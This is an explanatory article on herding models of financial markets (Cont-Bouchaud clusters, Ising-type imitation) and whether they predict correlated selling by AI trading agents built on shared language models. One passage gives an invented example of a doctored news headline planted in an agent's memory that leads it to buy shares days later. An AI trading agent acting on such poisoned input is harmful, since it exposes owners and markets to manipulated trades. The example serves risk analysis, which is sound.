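# Do herding models of financial markets predict correlated failures among AI trading agents?

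## Background: how orders move prices and what an AI trading agent is

Herding models of financial markets explain large price moves as the result of traders copying one another. The best-known models describe human traders. Some firms now use programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to make trading decisions, and many of these programs could end up running on the same model and reading the same news. Judging whether herding models apply to these programs first requires understanding how orders move prices.

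### Orders, depth and price impact

An order is an instruction to buy or sell some amount of an asset. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits until someone trades against it. A market order trades immediately against the waiting limit orders. *Types of Orders*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, defines a market order as one that guarantees the trade will happen but doesn't guarantee the price. The waiting orders make up the order book. The highest buying price in the book is the bid, and the lowest selling price is the ask.

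Excess demand is buy orders minus sell orders, counting only the orders that arrive during a given period. It can differ from zero even though every trade has both a buyer and a seller, because a new order may trade with one that was already waiting.

*The price impact of order book events* (Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov, 2010) uses a simplified order book with the same number of shares at every price. Suppose prices in such a book move in one-cent steps, with buyers waiting for 1,000 shares at each price from $50.00 down and sellers offering 1,000 at each price from $50.01 up. The price here means the midpoint between the bid and the ask, $50.005. In the next minute, some holders send market orders to sell 5,000 shares and new buyers bid for 2,000 at $50.00, so excess demand is −3,000 shares. The new buyers take 2,000 of the shares sold, and the other 3,000 use up the waiting orders at $50.00,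 $49.99 and $49.98. The bid is now $49.97 and the ask is still $50.01, so the midpoint has fallen by 1.5 cents to $49.99. The return, which is the price change as a fraction of the starting price, is about −0.03%.

Price impact is how far a given excess demand moves the price. Market depth is the same thing seen from the other end: the excess demand that it takes to move the price by one unit, here 2,000 shares per cent. With only 100 shares waiting at each level, the same net selling would have pushed the midpoint down 15 cents, or 0.3%. Traders call the first market deep and the second thin. If λ stands for depth, the rule is

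price change = excess demand ÷ λ

and this is the rule that Cont and Bouchaud, in *Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets*, put at the base of their model of imitating traders. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use nearly the same one for a simulated market with language-model traders, except that they divide net orders by the number of agents.

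Real order books are more complicated than the example, but a straight line still describes the relationship between order imbalance and price changes fairly well. Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov measured both over ten-second intervals in April 2010 for 50 stocks chosen at random from the S&P 500. They included cancellations in the imbalance because cancelling a buy order weakens the bid as much as a sale of the same size. On average, a straight line explained 65% of the variation in price changes, and a curve explained only 68%. The slope was steeper where depth was lower, as the example suggests. Part of the fit is circular, since some of the orders counted are the ones that changed the price. When the researchers excluded those orders for some of the stocks, the share explained fell to between 35% and 60%.

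The linear rule does not hold for a single very large order. Institutions split such orders into many small pieces, and the price moves roughly with the square root of the total, so an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (Maitrier and Bouchaud, 2025) shows how both regularities can hold at once when many of these large orders overlap and the impact of each one fades after it ends. The linear rule is an approximation for modest imbalances over short periods, and Cont and Bouchaud's model requires no more than that. In a mass sale, the square-root law suggests that the linear rule overstates the price fall, but the rule could also understate it, because market depth can vanish in a panic.

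Researchers also disagree about why orders move prices. The traditional view is that traders are informed on average, and their trades move the price by revealing what they know. Maitrier and Bouchaud argue that the market reacts mechanically to the flow of orders and that most trades carry little information. Both views are probably true to some degree. The mechanical view is more worrying for a market full of similar agents, because it implies that a mistaken sale moves the price about as far as a well-founded one.

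### Why independent orders mostly cancel

Cont and Bouchaud begin with a market in which traders act independently. In each period, each of N traders buys one share with probability *a*, sells one share with the same probability, and otherwise does nothing. Excess demand, the number of buy orders minus the number of sell orders, averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(2*a*N). With 10,000 traders and *a* equal to one quarter, about 5,000 trade in any period, but the standard deviation of excess demand is only √5,000, or about 71 shares. Nearly all buy orders are matched by sell orders, typically leaving an imbalance of a little over 1% of orders to move the price. If the market had 100 times as many traders, it would have 100 times as many orders but only 10 times the typical imbalance.

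By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities with finite variance approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Excess demand is such a sum, and the price change is excess demand divided by λ, so returns should also be approximately normal. Under a normal distribution, a move of more than five standard deviations in either direction happens about once in 1.7 million periods, or once in some 7,000 years if a period is a trading day. In the example, with 5,000 active traders, five standard deviations is an imbalance of only 354 shares between buying and selling.

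Orders cancel only if traders act independently, even when there are many of them. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 active traders sell together for some common reason. This tenth of the traders contributes −500 to excess demand, seven times the usual imbalance. Ross and colleagues make the general point for AI agents that independent deviations cancel out, while correlated ones persist however many agents join. But Cont and Bouchaud note that the central limit theorem still holds under weak dependence, so a mild tendency to agree with a few others would not change the bell curve. A theory of large price moves therefore needs strong dependence.

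### Fat tails

Real returns have fat tails, which means that extreme values occur much more often than they would under a normal distribution (the bell curve). The usual measure is excess kurtosis. It is the average fourth power of each return's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3 so that a normal distribution scores zero. Because of the fourth power, a few extreme days can largely determine the result. A stock that moves 1% up or down on 99 days out of 100, and 10% on the remaining day, has an excess kurtosis of about 22. Without that one day, it would be −2.

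Cont and Bouchaud cite excess kurtosis between 2 and 50 for daily returns. It gets much larger over shorter intervals. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, studied the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from October 2018 to March 2019 and found excess kurtosis from 10 to more than 1,000 for one-minute returns. Hourly returns had less, but still more than simulated normal returns. Fat tails also predate electronic markets. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, found them in monthly prices going back to 1871, in recent futures prices and in two cryptocurrencies. In their data, losses also had a fatter tail than gains, but Ratliff-Crain and colleagues did not consistently find this asymmetry in individual stocks.

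The model of independent coin-flippers is wrong, but that doesn't show that traders herd, because fat tails have other possible causes. If some traders are so much larger than others that the variance of individual orders is infinite, independent trading can produce fat tails by itself. Cont and Bouchaud reject this explanation because the measured variance of returns would then keep growing as more data came in, whereas in practice it settles down. A more serious alternative to herding is that volatility changes over time. Returns might be roughly normal on any given day, with a narrow bell curve on calm days and a wide one on volatile days, and the combined distribution would still have fat tails.

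This second explanation accounts for a good part of the effect. When Ratliff-Crain and colleagues adjusted returns for each day's volatility and the usual pattern within the day, average excess kurtosis dropped below one for intervals of 15 minutes or longer. Some excess kurtosis remained at shorter intervals, and Safari and colleagues also found fat tails after a comparable correction. These adjustments leave less for herding to explain. But something must still make some days more volatile than others, and traders acting together are one possible cause.

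### What an AI trading agent is

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions and carry out tasks described in words. An AI trading agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act in a market. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent takes in prices, news and company reports, looks up stored information from earlier trades, reasons about what to do and sends orders within set risk limits. It then uses the outcome in the next round. The agents surveyed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) write investment theses, decide how much to buy and place the orders, and some trade with real money.

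Some of these systems consist of one model with a memory. Others are organised like a trading firm, with separate agents acting as analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager that debate before the team places an order. Agents on such a team read one another's messages, but agents working for unconnected owners would ordinarily learn about each other only from what shows up in the market.

Differently configured agents may still have a great deal in common, most obviously the base model, which is the trained language model that many of them run on. Two agents with the same base model were trained on the same text, so they are likely to interpret an earnings report in similar ways. Ren and colleagues point out that vendors update the models they host without any action by users, so the version a firm tested may not be the version now trading, and an update could reach every agent on the model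 at about the same time. Still, even two copies of the same agent can act differently, because language-model agents do not reliably repeat a decision when given identical inputs.

Agents may also share a prompt or a product design. The prompt contains written instructions for the model, including what sort of trader to be, and the product design determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers. If a brokerage offered one trading assistant to all its customers, their agents would share both. If two firms' agents shared only a base model, one firm might instruct its agent to buy after a price fall and the other might instruct its agent to sell.

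Ross and colleagues mention news services, analyst commentary and social media as streams that many agents read at once. An error in one of these streams reaches every agent that reads it, and it can affect trades days later. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, a doctored headline about the chipmaker Nvidia enters an agent's memory on the first day and leads it to buy shares on the third day and again on the fifth.

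Finally, the surrounding software can enforce risk rules whatever the model concludes. A typical one is the stop-loss order, which becomes an order to sell once the price has dropped to a chosen level. Xia and colleagues list stop-losses that trigger simultaneously among the dangers of similar agents, though markets had this problem long before language models existed.

### Three ways to sell together

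Central bankers have begun to worry about the combination. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. Herding models seem to describe this situation. In Cont and Bouchaud's model, for instance, groups of traders who act as one produce fat-tailed returns, and agents built on the same base model could be treated as such a group. Whether this is valid depends on why the agents would act as one, and there are at least three possible causes.

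Imitation means that an agent sells because it observes others selling. Herding in the strict sense means following others instead of acting on one's own information. In a common response, agents that never observe one another sell because they process the same input in the same way. In price feedback, a fall in the price triggers further sales, for example through stop-losses, and these sales push the price down again.

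Trading records alone are often not enough to distinguish these causes. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticized earlier research on human investors for treating clusters of similar trades as herding, since a common reaction to a public announcement would produce the same clusters. The cause hardly affects the size of the immediate fall, because 3,000 shares of net selling use up the same waiting orders in every case. But it matters a good deal for prediction and prevention. For example, hiding each agent's trades from the others would stop direct imitation but not a common response.

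## The Cont-Bouchaud model: random groups of traders and large price moves

Many large price moves happen without obvious news. Cont and Bouchaud suspected that such moves come from traders' collective behaviour. Price changes would still follow a bell curve if traders agreed only mildly, so they built a model market in which traders belong to groups and all members of a group do the same thing. Most groups are small, but a few can be very large, and when a large one sells, other traders are unlikely to be buying on the same scale. The model's results depend almost entirely on the sizes of the groups.

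### Building the market

In a market of N traders, each pair is linked with probability c/N, independently of every other pair. Each trader has N − 1 possible partners, so the average number of links per trader is very nearly c, the coordination number. With 10,000 traders and c = 0.9, any given pair is linked with probability 0.00009, and the average trader has about 0.9 links.

Two linked traders always take the same action. If trader 1 is linked to trader 2, and trader 2 is linked to trader 3, all three act alike even though 1 and 3 are not directly linked. A cluster consists of a trader and everyone who can be reached from that trader by following links, so a trader without links is a cluster of one.

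In each period, every cluster buys with probability *a*, sells with probability *a*, and stays out with probability 1 − 2*a*. Each member of an active cluster trades one share, so a cluster of W traders adds W, −W or nothing to excess demand. The price change is

Δx = (W₁φ₁ + W₂φ₂ + W₃φ₃ + …) ÷ λ

where each W is the size of a cluster, each φ is +1 for buying, −1 for selling and 0 for staying out, and λ is market depth. Suppose ten traders form clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The group of five sells, the pair buys, one single trader buys and the other two stay out. Excess demand is −5 + 2 + 1 = −2, and if it takes 4 shares to move the price by a cent, the price falls by half a cent. When c is zero, every cluster has one member and the model becomes the market of independent traders, where orders mostly cancel.

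Cont and Bouchaud suggest that a cluster could be a set of people who share information and align their decisions, or the clients of a single fund manager. The equations are the same either way, because they require only that the members act together. *Transmission of Information and Herd Behavior*, Eguíluz and Zimmermann's extension of the model, adds that traders might also act as one because they use similar tools for analysis. So even a perfect fit to market data would be evidence that traders act in groups, but would not show whether they imitate each other.

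### How large the groups get

A randomly chosen trader is linked to c others on average, each of those is linked to c more on average, and so on. The expected size of that trader's group is therefore 1 + c + c² + c³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − c) when c is below 1. That is 10 traders at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. The sum ignores links that loop back to traders already counted, but these are rare enough to neglect in a large market with c below 1.

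The average cluster is much smaller than the average trader's group, because a large cluster counts only once in the average over clusters but once for each member in the average over traders. Nearly all of the roughly Nc/2 links join two separate clusters, which leaves about N(1 − c/2) clusters. At c = 0.9, 10,000 traders form about 5,500 clusters with an average of 1.8 members. About 41% of traders have no links.

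At c = 1, the probability that a cluster has W members falls in proportion to W^(−5/2) when W is large. This is a power law, which means that the same increase in proportion always brings the same drop in frequency. Clusters of 1,000 are about 316 times rarer than clusters of 100, and those are about 316 times rarer than clusters of 10. When c is slightly below 1, the power law holds only up to a certain size:

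P(W) ∝ W^(−5/2) × e^(−W/W\*)

The exponential factor makes clusters larger than W\* very rare. The preprint prints this factor with the wrong sign, which would make large clusters more common. The scaling law reviewed in *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* (Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues) implies that W\* grows as 1/(1 − c)² as c approaches 1. W\* is roughly 200 traders at c = 0.9 and 20,000 at c = 0.99, so a modest increase in the number of links allows far larger groups to form.

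### From group sizes to fat tails

Let N_order be the average number of traders who are active in a period, which equals 2*a*N. Cont and Bouchaud take 100 to 1,000 as typical for 15 minutes on the New York Stock Exchange of the 1990s. They let N grow very large while N_order stays fixed, so any given cluster trades only rarely. The excess kurtosis of returns is then

κ = (2c + 1) ÷ [N_order × (1 − c/2) × A(c) × (1 − c)³]

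where A(c) is a constant that makes the probabilities of all cluster sizes add up to one. The important factor is (1 − c)³, which is 0.001 at c = 0.9 and a millionth at c = 0.99. Because it is in the denominator, kurtosis can be large even when thousands of people are trading.

Cont and Bouchaud take A to be about 1/2 when c is near 1. With 1,000 orders and c = 0.9, they get an excess kurtosis of about 10, which is similar to what they report for busy markets over tens of minutes. But this value of A conflicts with their own appendices. The number of clusters of size W is N times the probability that a trader belongs to such a cluster, divided by W. Adding these up over all sizes must give the total number of clusters, N(1 − c/2), and this requires A to be 1/(1 − c/2). That is close to 2 when c is near 1. The two factors then cancel and the formula becomes

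κ = (2c + 1) ÷ [N_order × (1 − c)³]

With 1,000 orders, the two values of A give these results:

| c | Average size of a trader's group | Excess kurtosis with A = 1/2 | Excess kurtosis with A = 1/(1 − c/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 88 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 12,000 | 3,000 |

The correction weakens the argument only slightly, because raising c from 0.9 to about 0.93 brings excess kurtosis back to 10. In both columns, excess kurtosis rises about a thousandfold between c = 0.9 and c = 0.99.

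The case c = 0.9 shows why. The 1,000 active traders form only about 550 clusters, each making one independent decision. The average squared cluster size is about 18.2, and the average fourth power of cluster size is about 509,000. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the product of the number of active clusters and the square of the average squared size, or 509,000 ÷ (550 × 18.2²) ≈ 2.8. Rare, large clusters account for nearly all of the fourth power, because one cluster of 100 traders adds as much to it as 100 million single traders.

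Ordinary price moves also get larger. The standard deviation of excess demand is √(N_order/(1 − c)). For 1,000 traders, this is 100 shares at c = 0.9, compared with 32 if they acted independently.

The formula also implies that tails are fatter where there is less trading, because excess kurtosis is inversely proportional to the number of orders. Cont and Bouchaud cite evidence that shares in small companies, which trade less, have fatter tails than shares in large ones, even after allowing for changes in volatility. This supports the model only weakly, because other market theories also predict larger price swings in thin markets.

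### The giant cluster

At c = 1, the sum 1 + c + c² + … no longer has a finite value. Above that point, a giant cluster appears that holds a fixed fraction of all traders, however large the market is. Call this fraction S. A trader is outside the giant cluster only if none of the trader's links leads into it. The giant cluster has SN members, and the chance of having no link to any of them is (1 − c/N)^(SN), which is very close to e^(−cS) in a large market. This must equal 1 − S, the fraction of traders outside, so

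S = 1 − e^(−cS)

For c up to 1, the only solution is S = 0. At c = 1.1 the giant cluster holds 18% of traders, at c = 1.2 it holds 31%, and at c = 2 it holds 80%.

Cont and Bouchaud interpret a sale by this cluster as a market crash and a purchase as a boom. In a market of 10,000 traders with c = 1.2, about 3,100 traders would sell at once in a crash. This is about 44 times the typical imbalance of 71 shares in the earlier example of 10,000 independent traders. With a million traders, the ratio would be about 440, because the giant cluster grows in proportion to the number of traders, while the typical imbalance between independent traders grows only with the square root of that number.

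The giant cluster, like any other, is active with probability 2*a* in each period, so it doesn't necessarily trade as soon as it forms. If an average of 1,000 out of a million traders are active in each 15-minute period, the giant cluster trades about once in 1,000 periods, or once every eight trading weeks. A market that stayed at c = 1.2 would have six or seven enormous crashes or booms a year. Cont and Bouchaud avoid this by supposing that the giant cluster breaks up soon after it forms, so that a short panic gives way to normal trading. But their equations don't include a mechanism for the breakup. The model shows how severe a crash would be if a third of the market acted together, but it is much less informative about when this would happen.

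### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that clusters decide independently of one another. This is a strong assumption, because bad news could lead most clusters to sell at the same time, making excess demand large and negative even with c equal to zero. The model contains no news or private information, so traders have no evidence about what an asset is worth and buy or sell at random. Large groups are as likely to buy as small ones, and traders never run out of money or shares.

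In the model, prices have no effect on traders' behaviour. After a fall of 20%, everyone is as likely to sell as before, so one sale can't set off another. The value of c also comes from outside the model. Cont and Bouchaud suggest that herding gets stronger in uncertain times, which would raise c, but they leave the dynamics of c to later work. They also mention related models from physics in which traders respond to the market as a whole, some of which can include news.

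The model also assumes a network in which hardly any trader has many links, because links form at random. At c = 1, only about one trader in nine million has ten or more. Cont and Bouchaud deliberately exclude a central figure linked to everyone, since they want to describe a market in which information is spread out. A single AI provider with many trading customers would look more like that central figure.

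### Comparison with market data

The clearest numerical test is how quickly large moves become rarer as their size increases. If the share of returns larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), then α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. In the Cont-Bouchaud model, α is 3/2 as long as few clusters trade at once and the moves are below the exponential cut-off. This seemed to match real markets at first, because Cont and Bouchaud had estimates of 1.4 to 1.6 for real stocks and indexes.

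In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues used better data and found a different exponent. They had a record of every trade on the three main US stock markets in 1994 and 1995, from which they calculated about 40 million five-minute returns for the 1,000 largest companies. They divided each return by the company's volatility. The tail exponent was 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses, over a range from 2 to 100 standard deviations. With an exponent of 3, moves ten times as large are 1,000 times rarer, compared with about 32 times rarer for an exponent of 3/2.

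According to Samanidou and colleagues, most researchers in the field have come to accept a tail exponent of around 3, but estimates vary. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) reports earlier estimates between 2.5 and 4 for individual stocks and argues that the pattern doesn't deserve to be called a law. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) warns that the estimate can change with where the researcher decides the tail begins. For stocks, at least, the disputed values are well above 3/2.

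An exponent near 3 also makes it hard to estimate c from the kurtosis formula. If that exponent held all the way into the tail, the average fourth power of returns would be infinite, and measured kurtosis would tend to grow with sample size. Any given sample would still yield a value of c, but a longer sample would probably yield a higher one.

The model fails more plainly on volatility clustering, the tendency of turbulent days to follow turbulent days. Its clusters choose at random and without memory, so the size of one price move carries no information about the size of the next, as *Market Fluctuations*, a review of this family of models, points out. This omission is serious because much of the excess kurtosis disappeared when Ratliff-Crain and colleagues adjusted for changing volatility. The excess kurtosis that remained was less than one at intervals of 15 minutes or longer. With 1,000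 orders per period, the corrected formula gives an excess kurtosis of one at c = 0.86, some way from the critical point. If changing volatility has causes other than herding, a fairly modest degree of herding could be enough to explain the rest.

In *Econophysics of Stock and Foreign Currency Exchange Markets*, Ausloos also criticizes the model for failing to reproduce volatility clustering, and adds that its crashes occur without any warning pattern. The second criticism is weaker because it is disputed whether real crashes have such patterns. Some physicists have reported characteristic oscillations in prices before crashes, but Ausloos notes that critics object that the method has many adjustable parameters and has predicted crashes that never happened.

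Finally, c has to be close to 1 for the model to work, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. Cont and Bouchaud reply that c need only lie within a certain range, but that range is narrow. For a stock with 1,000 orders every 15 minutes, or 26,000 a day, c must be between about 0.96 and 0.99 to produce a daily excess kurtosis between 2 and 50, the span they cite for real returns. Slightly fewer links would make the tails unremarkable, and slightly more would create a giant cluster.

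### Repairs

In Eguíluz and Zimmermann's version, the number of links emerges from the simulation. It starts with 10,000 traders who have no links, and each step picks one trader at random. With probability 1 − *a*, this trader forms a link with another trader, which merges their two clusters. With probability *a*, the trader instead buys or sells, and everyone in the same cluster immediately does the same. The cluster then dissolves into single traders, on the assumption that its shared information is no longer useful. When *a* is 0.01, about 99 links form for every trade, and *c* fluctuates around 0.78, occasionally rising above 1. Returns have fat tails even though the researchers did not set *c* near the critical point.

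This solves only part of the tuning problem, because someone still has to choose *a*. If *a* is too small, very large clusters form between trades, and extreme returns become more common than a power law would allow. Eguíluz and Zimmermann acknowledge that nobody has reported such an excess in financial data. Their tail exponent is also further from reality, at 1/2 instead of 3/2, because the model picks traders at random, which makes a cluster of 100 traders 100 times as likely to be picked as an isolated trader. In later generalisations, such as *Herd Formation and Information Transmission in a Population*, the exponent depends on the details of the model, so 1/2 isn't a firm prediction of herding in general.

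The basic version doesn't produce long-lasting volatility clustering either, according to *Modeling interaction of trading volume in financial dynamics* (2008). One remedy is to let the speed at which information spreads depend on the latest price change. A price move then alters how many links form, which affects the size of later moves. *Persistence Probabilities of the German DAX and Shanghai Index* reports that this change creates volatility clustering and lets the model reproduce how long the German DAX index tends to stay above or below an earlier level in minute-by-minute data. Samanidou and colleagues describe another remedy, in which traders become more active when prices rise and less active when they fall. This produces volatility clustering, a link between trading volume and price swings, and the sharp peaks and flat valleys seen in real prices. Both remedies make behaviour depend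 on price, so their success supports a combination of herding and price feedback more than herding alone.

Other kinds of price dependence make less difference. *Market Fluctuations* describes simulations in which clusters were more likely to buy when the price was below its starting value and more likely to sell when it was above. This kept the price near its starting value but hardly changed the distribution of returns, which still had fat tails.

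Physicists have also placed the traders on a grid. Each site holds a trader with probability p, and traders on neighbouring sites belong to the same cluster. Here p corresponds to c, and on a square grid a giant cluster appears at p = 0.593. If traders move slowly between sites, groups change only gradually and volatility clusters in time. But the tail exponent on the grid is about 1.05, which is a worse match to real markets.

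In *Self-Organized Percolation Model for Stock Market Fluctuations*, Stauffer and Sornette try to correct the exponent and remove the need to tune p. They argue that the strength of herding varies over time, so they average over values of p from 1% to 59% instead of choosing one. They also try two other changes. One makes large clusters trade less often than small ones, on the grounds that big funds are cautious and their own trades move the price against them. The other makes the price change proportional to the square root of excess demand. The table gives exponents for the share of returns above a given size, which are one lower than the exponents in papers that describe the density of returns.

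| Version | Tail exponent |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 |
| Eguíluz and Zimmermann | 0.5 |
| Square grid at the critical point | about 1.05 |
| Square grid, varying p | about 1.5 |
| Square grid, varying p, large clusters trade less often | about 2.5 |
| Square grid, varying p, square-root price impact | about 2.9 |
| US stocks, Gopikrishnan and colleagues | about 3 |

Square-root impact doubles the tail exponent, because a return now exceeds x only if the cluster behind it is larger than a multiple of x². In the original model, with no other change, the exponent rises from 3/2 to exactly 3. It's doubtful that the square-root law applies there, however, because it describes single large orders spread over time, whereas the members of a cluster all trade in the same period. The exponent also depends on the network. Combining square-root impact with a varying p gives nearly 3 on the square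 grid, but Samanidou and colleagues report that it gives 4 on the random network that Cont and Bouchaud used.

A rival explanation uses the same arithmetic without herding. *Financial Return Distributions* describes a theory by Xavier Gabaix and colleagues in which the large orders come from large institutions. Trading volumes have a tail exponent of 1.5 and price impact grows with the square root of order size, which again gives an exponent of 3. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) lists both institutional size and herding among the proposed causes, and notes that earlier research had not measured how much each contributes. So we can't tell from an exponent of 3 whether a large sale came from one big fund or from many small traders who copied each other.

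All of these versions treat agreement within a cluster as instantaneous. *Amplified imitation in percolation model of stock market*, by Makowiec, Gnaciński and Miklaszewski, adds delayed imitation, in which some clusters copy in the next period what another cluster has just done. Their grid has about 390 clusters with more than two traders. When only about four of these decided for themselves and the others copied them directly, volatility was twice its level without copying. With about 40 independent clusters, roughly 90% were still copying, but volatility was at most 13% above its level without copying, and the distribution of returns was hard to distinguish from that of the ordinary model. The number of independent leaders apparently matters more than the share of followers. This is probably partly because the grid was at its critical point, where a single cluster can already hold much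 of the market, so a few extra followers add little. Makowiec and colleagues also looked for signs of such copying in 73 Warsaw stocks. They found possible cases mainly among weak companies with little trading, and call the results preliminary.

Economists have a more basic objection to this line of work. Samanidou and colleagues, a team of physicists and economists, write that it partly explains market behaviour by giving economic names to quantities that physicists already understood, and that it produces realistic results only under very specific settings. The objection seems right about the tail exponent, since researchers already knew the target was 3 when they chose the repairs that produce it. It applies less to the basic calculation of how groups affect excess demand, which is sound for any market in which traders act in groups, provided someone can measure how large the groups are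 and whether they decide independently.

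## Ising-type models: imitation, news and the critical point

In the Cont-Bouchaud model, two traders either make the same decision or ignore each other, and news plays no part. Ising-type models allow partial imitation and add an outside influence, such as news. The name comes from a model of magnets in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. Bouchaud (2013), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, credits the physicist Weidlich with applying the idea to human opinion in 1971. In market models, up and down represent buying and selling.

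### From individual choices to average opinion

Each trader chooses +1 (buy) or −1 (sell), and m is the average of these choices. If 60% buy and 40% sell, m is 0.2. The total pull on a trader is βm + h. The first term is the average choice multiplied by the imitation strength β. The second term, the field h, covers any pull towards buying or selling that doesn't come from other traders, such as a news report or a built-in bias.

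The pull makes one choice likelier without dictating it. A trader buys with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2(βm + h))), which is 50% when the pull is zero, 73% when it is 0.5 and 88% when it is 1. The trader's expected choice is the probability of buying minus the probability of selling, and this simplifies to tanh(βm + h), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. In a large market the random differences between traders average out, so the average choice equals the expected one:

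m = tanh(βm + h)

Here m appears on both sides because traders react to the average of all their choices. Physicists call this the Curie-Weiss or mean-field equation, because each trader responds to the overall average rather than to particular neighbours. Bouchaud considers this realistic in many settings, since traders can roughly infer total demand from the price change. He finds the usual arguments for the probability formula rather weak, but other smooth S-shaped rules lead to much the same behaviour.

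The imitation strength β measures the pull of others relative to the randomness in a trader's decisions. Traders who decide less randomly therefore have a higher β, even if they care no more about what others do, and their h is higher in the same proportion.

### The critical point

For numbers near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x. When news is weak and β is below 1, the equation is therefore approximately m = βm + h, which gives

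m ≈ h/(1 − β)

Imitation multiplies the effect of weak news by 1/(1 − β). The news first moves average opinion by h, imitation of that change adds βh, imitation of the addition adds β²h, and so on. The multiplier is 2 at β = 0.5, 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99. The sum has the same form as the one for the size of a trader's group in the Cont-Bouchaud model.

Suppose a mildly positive report gives every trader a push of h = 0.05. Solving the full equation gives these results:

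| Imitation strength β | Average opinion m | Share of traders buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1.2 | 0.73 | 86% |

If 10,000 traders each trade one share, the same report produces excess demand of 500 shares without imitation and about 3,500 at β = 0.9. The amplification is sevenfold rather than tenfold because tanh flattens as agreement grows.

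At the critical point, β = 1, m is roughly the cube root of 3h, so news a thousand times weaker moves opinion only about ten times less. Above the critical point, traders can agree without any news. At β = 1.2 and h = 0, for example, an even split is unstable, and the market settles with 83% of traders on one side or the other, depending on chance or history.

Even when there is news, the outcome depends on what traders were doing before it arrived. At β = 1.2 and h = 0.05, a market that starts out evenly split ends up with 86% buying, as in the table. But the equation has another stable solution at m = −0.50, where three quarters of traders are selling. If most traders were already selling when the good news came, the market settles there, because the other sellers influence each trader more than the news does. Slightly stronger news, with h above 0.056, would switch the majority to buying.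 Random choices could also do so eventually, but Bouchaud shows that the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of traders.

The critical imitation strength depends on which actions traders can take. *Characterizing financial crisis by means of the three states random field Ising model* (Murota and Inoue, 2013) adds the option of waiting. The critical value is then 1 divided by the share of traders who are active when opinion is balanced. If traders under no influence are equally likely to buy, sell or wait, two thirds are active and the critical value is 1.5. A market with a measured β of 1.2 would be above its critical point if traders could only buy or sell, but below it if they could also wait.

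The equation also shows why agreement alone is poor evidence of imitation. An average opinion of 0.35 can come from weak news and strong imitation (h = 0.05, β = 0.9) or from strong news and no imitation (h = 0.37, β = 0). The two cases differ in how they respond to a small change in the news. Raising h by 0.01 moves average opinion by about 0.04 in the market with imitation and by less than 0.01 in the market without it.

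Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, in *Crashes as Critical Points*, rejected the idea that crashes happen because everyone reads the same newspaper and independently decides to sell. Nobody could identify the news responsible in 1929 and 1987, and without such news everyone would have had to become irrational in the same way at the same moment, an assumption they found distasteful. That assumption is less far-fetched for programs that share a base model, since they could well share a mistake.

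### Traders with different leanings

So far all traders have had the same tendencies and have differed only by chance. In the random-field Ising model, each trader also has a fixed personal leaning towards buying or selling. In the simplest version there is no randomness in decisions. A trader buys if the leaning plus βm + h is above zero, and otherwise sells. Average opinion is then

m = 1 − 2P(−h − βm)

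where P(x) is the share of traders whose leaning is below x. What matters is how β compares with the spread of leanings. If leanings follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the critical point is at β ≈ 1.25σ. Bouchaud prints a figure of about 2.5σ, but the condition for the critical point in the same paper gives half of that.

Suppose β = 1 and the news, h, slowly gets worse. If leanings are widely spread, with σ = 2, few traders are close to changing their minds at any moment. As h goes from −0.18 to −0.19, the share of buyers falls by about a third of a percentage point, from 44%. With σ = 0.5, many traders have nearly the same leaning. If this market started out optimistic, 86% are still buying at h = −0.18, because each sees that most others are buying, but only 1% are buying at h = −0.19.

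After this collapse, the market doesn't jump back until h rises to about +0.18, well above the −0.18 at which it fell, because the traders who are now selling keep imitating one another. This dependence on the market's past is called hysteresis. Between the two thresholds, the same news can accompany either a market full of buyers or one full of sellers.

Opinion changes in avalanches. When one trader switches from buying to selling, m falls by 2/N, which slightly increases the pressure on everyone else to sell. That may be enough to make a few traders who were close to switching do so, and they can then tip others. If each switch causes n more on average, an avalanche contains 1/(1 − n) traders on average. In the example with σ = 0.5, the average is about two traders at h = −0.1 and about nine at h = −0.18. At the threshold, n reaches 1 and an avalanche can include most of the market.

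In Bouchaud's account of a financial crisis, confidence is high at first, and then inflation or overpriced assets make the system less trustworthy. The most cautious investors sell, which makes others wonder whether to sell too. Prices decline slowly if imitation is weak, but if it is strong, investors stay confident for a while only because everyone else is, until a small piece of bad news destroys that confidence. A crisis can also start without any change in h if uncertainty makes people rely more on each other, raising β past its critical value.

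The jump also depends on whom traders observe. In a tree-like network, the random-field model has no jump, however strong the imitation, unless each trader watches at least four others. A market where everyone sees the price is closer to the mean-field case, in which jumps happen easily.

### Births, mobile phones and applause

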